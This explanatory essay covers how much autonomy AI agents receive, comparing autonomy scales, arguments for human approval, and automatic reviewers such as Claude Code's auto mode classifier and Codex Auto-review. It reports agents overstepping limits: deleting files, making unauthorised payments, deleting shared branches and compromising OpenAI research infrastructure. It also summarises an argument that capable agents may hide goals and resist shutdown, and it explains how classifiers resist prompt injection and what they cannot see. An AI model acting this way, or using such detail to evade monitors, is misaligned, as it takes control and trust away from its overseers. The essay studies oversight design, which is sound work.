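# How much autonomy to give an AI system: full autonomy, human approval and enforced limits

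## What autonomy means and how it is graded

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions as well as write text, such as running code, sending an email, changing a record or moving money. Its autonomy is how far its designers have built it to act without a person's involvement. One agent may run unattended from the first instruction to the last action, while another built on the same model stops at set points for a person to approve the next step. Running unattended is faster and lets the agent adapt as it goes, but stopping gives a person a chance to catch mistakes and makes someone accountable for the decision. Engineers faced this choice decades before language models existed, and they have drawn up several scales for grading autonomy.

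An invented but ordinary example is an agent that checks and pays a firm's supplier invoices, about 200 a month. Its tools let it read the invoice inbox, look up purchase orders and delivery records, email suppliers and send payments through the bank. When a packaging supplier sends an invoice for €8,400, the model receives the text of the invoice and a description of the tools. It then proposes an action in a fixed format, in this case looking up the matching purchase order. Ordinary software around the model carries out the lookup and returns the result as text. The model then proposes its next action, perhaps checking the delivery record, and after that perhaps sending a payment. This loop repeats until the model marks the job as finished or something halts it.

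The model only proposes a payment, and the surrounding software makes it, so the proposal can be checked before any money moves. An approval gate is a point between proposal and execution where an action waits until a reviewer, human or automatic, allows or refuses it. The agent's operating context is the set of tasks, data, tools, places and conditions in which its designers intend it to work. Here that includes one firm's invoices, the suppliers on its books, its accounting system and one bank account.

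### Autonomy, capability and tools

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Much of their argument depends on the word "designed", because it makes autonomy a design choice separate from capability, which is how well an agent performs its tasks. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can have a great deal if someone gives it a simple job and leaves it alone.

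They also separate autonomy from the range of tools. Their example of high autonomy with few tools is an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator. Similarly, if the firm takes away the invoice agent's payment tool and lets it run overnight, flagging mismatches for the morning, the agent acts alone as much as before but can do the firm far less damage.

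Some researchers separate autonomy from capability less sharply. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, reports that on the scale Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, autonomy increases as capabilities grow. The two views can be reconciled, because capability limits which levels of autonomy are sensible for a task, and the developer still has to choose one of them.

Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the request, which can be another AI agent. An agent that constantly checks in with a second agent therefore has low autonomy on their scale, even if no human is watching either of them.

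### The older scales

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from the remote control of undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The list below follows the shorter wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*:

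1. The computer offers no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
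10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Level 5 is an approval gate, so the agent acts only if a person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so if the clerk is at lunch, a level 6 agent pays the invoice and a level 5 agent does not. From level 7 upward, the agent acts without giving the person a chance to object, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person finds out. The scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) grades AI help with programming on five levels of its own and matches each to a range of these ten.

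A single number can't describe a system's autonomy well, because a system does several kinds of work. Parasuraman and colleagues split that work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. The invoice agent might read every incoming invoice (acquisition) and match it against orders and deliveries (analysis) by itself, leave the decision to pay to a clerk, and then send the money automatically once the clerk approves. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work and does not simply replace them. The clerk, for example, now checks the agent's matching instead of checking the invoices directly.

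Grading automation in cars also involves deciding who responds when something goes wrong. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually known as J3016, has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but at either level the driver watches the road, supervises the system and takes over immediately when necessary.

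At Level 3 the system does all of the driving, including watching the road, within its operational design domain (ODD), an explicit specification of the conditions it can handle. The person in the driver's seat doesn't have to supervise but is still the fallback, and must take over when the system signals. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At Level 4 the system is also the fallback, so anyone aboard is a passenger. If a part fails or the car is about to leave its ODD, the system brings the car to a stable stop, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. A Level 5 system has no ODD limits and can drive wherever a human driver could manage.

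The standard distinguishes monitoring from being reachable. Someone who hears a fire alarm was not necessarily monitoring it. A Level 2 driver has to monitor, while a Level 3 user only has to respond. An office worker who gets a pop-up asking for approval is much closer to the Level 3 user, because the worker may not have seen anything the agent did before the pop-up.

SAE International also bases its levels on the role a person is designed to have, whatever that person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. By the same logic, a finance manager who clicks "approve" without reading is still the approver, and the level doesn't measure how well they review. Each level applies to the feature in use rather than the whole vehicle, so one car can pass through several levels on one trip. An agent can likewise send routine emails at one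 level and payments at another.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what its user still has to do. They hold the model, tools and request constant and change only the user's role, from operator (L1) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (L5). The invoice agent's user can take any of these five roles. Suppose two of this month's invoices need checking. A printer has billed for 600 catalogues, but the delivery record shows 500. The packaging supplier's €8,400 invoice lists a new bank account for payment, which may be a genuine change or a fraud.

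When the user is the operator, a clerk does the work and the agent helps when called, in effect stopping after every request. The clerk opens the printer's invoice and asks the agent to compare it with the delivery record, and the agent reports that 100 catalogues are missing. It may offer to write to the printer, but it sends nothing until the clerk accepts. The clerk decides what to pay and makes the payments.

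As a collaborator, the clerk shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan for all 200 invoices, and the clerk edits it, keeping the disputed bills and those from new suppliers and delegating the routine ones. The two then work in parallel in the same ledger. The agent checks and pays its share, reports when it gets stuck, and hands over any invoice the clerk wants to take. The clerk does not have to approve each delegated payment, so if the packaging invoice was classed as routine, the agent could pay it before the clerk sees it.

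When the clerk is a consultant, the agent runs the whole payment cycle and stops when it needs knowledge or a preference that the clerk has. It might ask whether to pay the printer for 500 catalogues now or withhold all payment until the rest arrive, or whether the packaging supplier has changed banks. The clerk answers by message and can pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but may be unable to edit its work directly.

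The approver's role is narrower still. Before the run, the finance manager lists the actions that need approval: any payment above €5,000, and any payment to an account the firm has not used before. The agent decides everything else alone. It decides to pay the printer for 500 catalogues and writes to explain why. The packaging invoice meets both conditions, so the agent prepares the payment and waits for a yes or no. It also stops when it lacks something only a person can supply, such as a password. The approver's role differs from the consultant's partly because a consultant is asked what to do, while an approver is asked to confirm a finished choice. Much depends on the manager's list, and Feng and colleagues admit that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. It is easy to write down a limit of €5,000, but harder to write a rule that covers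 "anything odd".

With the user as observer, the agent never stops to ask. It decides how to handle the new bank account, perhaps by emailing the supplier for confirmation, and then whether to pay or hold the invoice. The manager can read the activity log and halt all of the agent's activity with an emergency off-switch, but this does not recover money that has already left the account.

These roles have begun to appear in companies' risk procedures. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts the agents a company builds for itself into risk tiers. It adopts all five roles and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

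### Where the scales disagree

Roughly, a semi-autonomous system does some of the work alone but needs a person to approve or supervise the rest. A fully autonomous system acts without any approval step, and people can at most watch it or switch it off.

| Scale | What it grades | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who makes a decision, and what the person learns of it | Level 5, with level 6 on the border | Levels 7 to 10 |
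| Parasuraman and colleagues | Degree of automation in each of four functions | High on some functions, low on others | High on all four |
| SAE International | Who drives, who watches the road, who is the fallback | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 inside its domain, Level 5 anywhere |
| Feng and colleagues | What role the user has | L2 to L4 | L5 |

The two scales match only loosely, and they differ most over the word "full". SAE International reserves "full driving automation" for Level 5, where the system has no domain limits. A driverless taxi confined to one city centre has only "high" automation, even with nobody at the wheel. Feng and colleagues don't consider the size of the operating context when they grade autonomy. They count an agent shut inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, as fully autonomous if nobody can steer it, and they think a sandbox is one of the few places where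 building such an agent may be justified.

The driving standard and the user-role scale also differ in how they grade a system that stops and waits for human help. In one of the driving standard's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle still counts as driverless and keeps its Level 4 grade, because the assistant gave advice and did not drive. An office agent that stopped and waited for a go-ahead in the same way would count as L4 at most on the user-role scale, one step short of full autonomy.

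Scales also use similar or identical labels for different things. On Morris and colleagues' scale, "AI as a consultant" means an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, while "user as a consultant", on another scale, means that the agent is in charge and calls on the person. "Level 4" can mean a computer that only suggests an action, an agent that waits for approval, or a car with no driver. SAE International lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms.

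Autonomy is also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks with no user, then adding user involvement step by step until its success rate passes a threshold. The agent's grade is set by the least involvement it needs to pass. But an agent can fail the first round either because its developer built it to wait for approval or because it is not good enough to manage alone. An agent of the second kind would get a low autonomy grade, yet once deployed it could still send out payments with nobody watching. Cihon, Stein, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, avoid test runs and score the code that runs the agent for impact and oversight. This costs less and is safer, but it counts what an agent can affect as part of its autonomy, so it doesn't fit a definition that keeps reach and autonomy separate.

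### The trade-off

Each time an AI system stops for human review, it takes up time and someone's attention. If the system acts without stopping, the action takes effect before anyone can object, and in a long task one early error can spread through the steps that follow. When the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's corrections may also introduce errors that the agent would have avoided, as Feng and colleagues point out.

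A little arithmetic puts the choice in its simplest form. Suppose a share *p* of the agent's actions is harmful, each harmful action costs *L*, a reviewer misses a share *m* of them, and each review costs *c*. Reviewing every action pays for itself when

*p* × (1 − *m*) × *L* > *c*.

If one invoice in 500 is a fraud that would cost €8,400, and the reviewer never misses one, review saves an average of €16.80 per invoice, more than the €3 of a clerk's time it takes. If the reviewer misses half the frauds, the saving drops to €8.40, which still covers the clerk's time. If only one invoice in 5,000 is fraudulent, even a perfect reviewer saves just €1.68 per invoice, and the firm loses money by checking. This calculation leaves out harmless payments blocked by mistake, suppliers' wait for their money, and the value of having a person who can answer for the payment afterwards.

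## The case for requiring human approval

The case for requiring human approval rests largely on harms that this arithmetic counts as small or leaves out. A firm can absorb a loss of €8,400 and may recover the money, but nobody can make a leaked medical file private again. Supporters of approval also think that harm becomes more likely as a system gains control over its own work. The best-known statement of that view is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After reviewing AI products and research, they conclude that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system". They want developers to build semi-autonomous systems instead.

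### Control and risk, level by level

Mitchell and colleagues grade an agent by how much the AI model decides about the running of the program around it. Here are their five levels, applied to the invoice office:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | The model summarises an invoice and the program prints the summary |
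| Router | Which branch the program takes | How each step works | The model sends invoices to a "routine" or a "disputed" queue |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the program does | The model picks the order number to look up |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which tools exist | The model looks up orders, emails suppliers and sends payments until the job is done |
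| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing | The model has no tool for a supplier's website, so it writes a program that logs in, and runs it |

This scale doesn't take approval into account, so the invoice agent is a multi-step agent whether the manager approves every payment or none. Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", so the ban in their title doesn't cover an unattended agent with a fixed set of tools. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position but applies the term to systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight, which the invoice agent doesn't do either. However, the reasons in both papers apply more widely than their definitions, and the case for requiring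 approval depends on those reasons.

To compare levels of autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values. They judge that more autonomy increases risk for nine of these, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they judge that both the risks and the benefits grow. For example, an agent that does more alone saves more time if it is accurate but leaves more errors to clean up if it is not.

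Safety matters most in their analysis because it covers loss of life and a safety failure can cause others. An attacker who hijacks an agent and steals confidential data can then use the data to damage the user's finances or find new victims. They also argue that an agent that can create new processes may act outside the fixed scope of the rules people write. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can block it from contacting third parties, for example. Developers lose that built-in protection once the agent writes its own code.

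Mitchell and colleagues based this judgement on reasoning and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their claim to find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy also goes further than their own analysis, which lists complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate among the benefits at the top level. They are more careful in preferring semi-autonomous systems, saying that the balance of risk and benefit depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and how humans are involved.

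### Actions nobody can undo

The argument from irreversibility has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the actions an agent may take do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Tests before deployment cannot find all of them, because an agent chooses its own steps.
3. Review after the action comes too late.
4. So someone must check each such action after the agent proposes it and before it takes effect.

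In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) defend the first two premises. They cite agents that silently deleted files or made unauthorised payments, and note that testing long sequences of actions costs far more than testing single answers. They want people to assess an agent's actions while it runs, because reading only the finished output also misses errors.

The 2025 paper gives an example from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the false alarm only by comparing different warning systems. This supports a human check, but those people had a second source of evidence, while a manager who sees only the agent's own summary of an invoice has nothing to compare it with.

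The argument for requiring human approval covers only actions that nobody can undo, so it holds even though people can't approve everything an agent does. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends human involvement where mistakes can do serious harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing, but describes it as often impractical, for example in chat applications with millions of users. Even people who want coding agents to run with less supervision tend to keep human approval for actions that can't be undone. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", specifications that replace step-by-step prompting, and found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated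 on actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems.

A larger gap is that the premises support the need for a check before the act, but not the conclusion that a person must do the checking. That conclusion needs the further premise that people catch harmful actions that software would let through.

### Errors that build up

An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. If it misreads a delivery record, it may withhold a payment, write to the supplier about a shortage that never happened and then treat the supplier's angry reply as a dispute. In multi-step agents, Mitchell and colleagues expect chains of errors to lead to misleading conclusions that become increasingly hard to spot. If errors spread this way and the agent doesn't reliably notice them, a person should step in before they go far.

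Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of its steps, independently each time, and any uncorrected error spoils the job. A 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), but a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a person checks the work after every 20 steps and fixes 80% of the stretches that contain errors, the 100-step job succeeds 83% of the time. If they fix half, it succeeds 62% of the time.

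On these assumptions, even a mediocre reviewer helps a great deal, and this benefit takes only five reviews, whereas approving every step would take 100. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer never makes anything worse and that the agent never corrects itself. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that human bias and error can also compound and increase the risk. The argument supports regular checkpoints more strongly than it supports approval of each action.

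Errors can also build up in the agent itself. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) covers agents that change their own models, memory, tools or workflows with no human veto, and reports that safety declined with each kind of change. SEAgent, which works through a computer screen, completed unsafe tasks on the RiOSWorld test 39.5% of the time before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards. In other studies, agents that had gained experience only on harmless tasks became easier to attack on later, riskier ones. These results show that unattended self-modification can make agents less safe, but not how much a human veto would have helped. The survey leaves open whether such a system can stay safe without any human input.

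### Someone who could have refused

The accountability argument holds that a person can fairly answer for a decision only if they could have refused it. When an agent runs unattended, nobody can refuse its individual actions. So if someone must answer for every consequential action, a person must approve each one first. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) make the related point that people need to be able to say "no" when a system moves away from human values and goals. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) lists explicit accountability among the advantages of systems in which people give feedback and take control when the stakes are high.

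Feng and colleagues agree that greater autonomy makes it harder to trace who is accountable. But a person still has to start the invoice agent. The finance manager who gave it access to the bank account could have refused, and might reasonably have to answer for what followed. Defenders of approval need to explain why that earlier decision isn't enough to hold someone accountable, which is partly a question of law and moral theory.

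Supporters of required approval also need to explain what counts as a real chance to refuse. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses that proposal and finds the criteria for meaningful approval still unclear. A manager with ten seconds and a two-line summary can technically refuse a payment, but has little real chance to judge whether to.

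### Keeping the skill to decide

People should keep making decisions themselves so that they stay in practice. A clerk learns to judge invoices by judging them, and if an agent takes over that work, the clerk will be less able to step in when the agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is when something goes wrong. An article from MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, quotes Schrage making a similar point, that each delegation is a choice about "which forms of judgment get practiced, which get outsourced".

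This may be a good reason to keep people working, but it is a weak reason to make them approvers. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to do their own job and also supervise the agent, which produces material faster than they can read it. As requests pile up, the user pays less attention to each one, a problem known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also describe research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

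Two researchers who co-wrote the 2025 paper therefore came to doubt that keeping a person in the loop is enough, though they still consider oversight essential. They propose redesigning the reviewer's job. Developers would add deliberate pauses at important moments and displays that help reviewers who have lost track of what the agent is doing. Employers would rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. On the user-role scale, this practice would make the clerk an operator or collaborator for part of the week, which maintains the skill better than clicking "approve" does.

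### Building AI that does not act

A more radical proposal is to stop building general-purpose agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gain power, since an agent that has been switched off can't achieve its goal. Developers don't know how to rule this out. They may specify a goal badly, or an agent may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. An agent weaker than the people around it would have reason to hide such a goal until it was strong enough to act on it.

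If that is right, an approval gate offers limited protection against the most capable systems. The reviewer would be judging proposals from a system with a reason to mislead them. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through its human operators. Because the probability of disaster is unknown and the harm could extend to human extinction, they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which developers should not run potentially catastrophic experiments before evaluating the risks carefully.

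Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, "Scientist AI", that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. To avoid predictions that influence the events they describe, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution that extra computation would bring it closer to.

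They foresee three uses: helping human scientists, helping researchers build smarter AI more safely, and checking the actions that agents propose. The check would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if

P(harm | action, context) > *t*,

where *t* is the highest risk people will accept. If the system put the chance of fraud in the €8,400 payment at 30% and the firm had set *t* at 1%, the payment would not go out.

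Scientist AI is a research plan, and it has some clear difficulties. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A system that only answers questions can therefore easily become an agent, and they propose technical, security and legal safeguards against this. Scientist AI also cannot carry out tasks such as paying invoices. People who want such tasks done would still use an agent, with Scientist AI replacing the human who reviews and approves its actions. The proposal therefore leads to automatic review, even though it starts from a deeper distrust of agents than most supporters of human approval have shown.

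### Human control as a political demand

The British government made a political version of the case on November 30, 2026. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Its main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, built on four "guardrails":

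- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept away from bad actors.

Burnham's call for global action was based on evidence from the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

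The government asks only that a person be able to tell when something is going wrong and step in, which is closer to giving an observer an off-switch than to requiring approval first. That may be enough for a training run that lasts weeks, if people can recognise the danger in time, but it does little about a bank transfer that takes a second. The 2024 red line on self-improvement was stricter because it required explicit approval beforehand.

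### Does risk rise steadily with autonomy?

The premise most open to doubt is that risk rises steadily with autonomy, so that a half-supervised system is safer than an unsupervised one. This premise is still widely used. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes the loss of human oversight as a risk that grows with the autonomy people grant. But it attributes this to agents becoming more capable and gaining access to more tools, which can happen at any level of autonomy.

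The levels in the 2025 paper also combine these factors. An agent that moves from the fourth level to the fifth can write its own tools, so it can reach more as well as decide more. Feng and colleagues' example of an unattended agent with only a calculator shows that an agent can decide a great deal while reaching very little. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) adds that the kind of risk changes as autonomy increases: less autonomous agents misuse fixed scripts, while more autonomous ones can form unsafe plans from corrupted subgoals. Anyone who places these risks on a single scale has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

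If nothing else changes, adding a reviewer who can only block actions to an unattended agent does not increase the harm it does. Even a reviewer who misses every harmful action leaves the firm no worse off, apart from the reviewer's wages, the delays and any useful actions blocked by mistake. Supervision could increase the harm if, for example, the reviewer made bad corrections or the firm relaxed its other limits because a person was signing off.

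An agent with enforced limits and no approver can lose less money than one with full access and an approver. Suppose one firm gives its agent full access to the bank account and relies on an approver who misses a share *m* of frauds worth €8,400 each. The firm loses an average of *m* × €8,400 per attempted fraud. Another firm has no approver but keeps at most €1,000 in the agent's account, and its clerks pay larger invoices themselves. Its agent can lose at most €1,000 per fraud. The firm with the approver does better on this measure only if *m* is below about 12%. If the approver misses half the frauds, the firm loses an average of €4,200 per attempt, more than four times the other firm's maximum. Which design is safer depends on how attentive the approver is and how tightly the other firm can limit its agent. Crash records for supervised and driverless cars offer a similar real-world comparison.

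## The case for unattended operation with automatic checks

A firm can let an agent run unattended and still keep the approval gate by replacing the human approver with an automatic reviewer. In the invoice office, a second AI model could check each proposed payment against the manager's instructions and the firm's rules before any money moves. A limit such as the €1,000 balance would cap the loss when the reviewer made a mistake. People who favour this design accept the argument from irreversibility, except for its premise that a person has to do the checking.

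Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and test software by running commands on a computer. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of the automatic reviewers in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Both companies sell these agents and ran or paid for nearly all of the tests.

### More actions than anyone can approve

The number of actions AI agents take is rising fast, and human attention doesn't grow with it. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that in mid-August agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly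 half of tasks* (2026).

Manual approval can create a long queue even when only a small share of actions need it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have stopped to wait for a person. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 12 hours, and the agent does nothing while it waits.

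Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also argue that this friction makes agents less safe. A frustrated user can switch Codex to Full Access mode, which removes the limits the computer enforces, or write a standing rule that approves every command beginning with "python". A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so the rule approves nearly everything. The researchers found a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI doing this. One settings file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the protections off.

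Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. For these users, the alternative to an automatic reviewer is no check at all, so the reviewer doesn't have to be very good to be an improvement.

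How widely this argument applies depends on who controls the settings. A developer working alone can turn protection off, but the clerk in the invoice office can't if the finance manager has made approval mandatory, and both companies let administrators lock the rules for a whole organisation. People may still pay little attention to a mandatory approval step, since Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see.

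Some tasks also take too long for step-by-step approval. Claude Code's original settings required approval for every file change and shell command, so a user couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. If the agent needed approval overnight, it would wait until morning. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, now leaves research agents running overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Other tasks, such as steering a car, happen too fast for a person to approve each action.

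### What agents accomplish alone

The case for running agents unattended also depends on their ability to complete tasks without help. OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks assigned by staff without human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

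EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Watching a training run overnight is tedious for a person, and an agent that misses a problem may waste some computing time. A firm would need a much higher success rate before it let an agent pay suppliers unattended.

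OpenAI's researchers find the agents worth using. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would, hypothetically, have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But interviewees complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an independent evaluation, tentatively concluded that research without a clearly defined goal is still hard for frontier agents.

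OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. A person who steps in may tell the agent that it has misunderstood the experiment or should try another method. An automatic reviewer can't replace that help, because it only allows or refuses the agent's next action. An agent that still needs such guidance will do worse unattended, however good the reviewer is.

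Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but "led" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In a separate comparison, business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Teams that adopt a new tool early may have been busier to begin with, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

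A success rate also leaves out the harm that agents do while they work. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. A firm that benefits from unattended work has to weigh losses like these against the time it saves, and an automatic reviewer is meant to make them rarer.

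### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic introduced its automatic reviewer, auto mode, in March 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the kind of incident Anthropic designed the reviewer to prevent. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a coding project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

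In auto mode, a proposed action first meets any rules the user has written that forbid it or require a question. If none apply, the software sorts it into one of three tiers:

1. Claude Code immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, along with anything covered by the user's narrower standing permissions. It ignores permissions broad enough to let arbitrary programs run.
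2. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Everything else goes to an AI model that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, outside services, and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The deletion command falls into the third tier. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, block or allow, and is instructed to block if in doubt. An allowed action runs immediately. If the first stage flags the action, the same model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the flagged ones.

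The classifier follows a written policy with more than twenty blocking rules. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping the review that protects other people's work. The classifier checks each action against these rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion on a shared server.

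Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed and past actions. It removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one ("the user implicitly approved this earlier") could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results to protect the classifier against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page to divert the agent from its task. When Anthropic restored the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier caught the most harm when given only the actions, but it then blocked things users had plainly requested.

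This choice limits what the classifier can check. Suppose the packaging supplier's invoice says that the finance manager has already approved the new bank account. The agent may accept this claim and repeat it, but the classifier would see neither the invoice nor the agent's explanation. It would see only the manager's request to pay the month's routine bills and a proposed transfer of €8,400. If its policy listed the firm's known accounts, it could block the transfer, but it would also block a genuine change that the supplier had confirmed by a letter in the inbox. Without a list, it couldn't tell whether the agent had copied the account number correctly or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for a classifier that is harder to manipulate.

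The agent still reads the invoice, so a separate probe scans tool results first and adds a warning if they look like an attack. A successful injection would have to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and produce an action that passes a classifier that never received the hidden text. Claude Code also checks any job that the agent hands to a second agent, because the second agent's classifier would otherwise treat the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it.

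After a refusal, the session continues, and Claude Code gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer route without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If the agent is running where no one can answer, Claude Code ends the process.

### Review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released its Auto-review mode in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit within chosen folders and run local commands without asking anyone. It must ask for permission to do anything the sandbox forbids, such as contacting a website. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the new mode a "reviewer swap". The sandbox stays the same, but requests go to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

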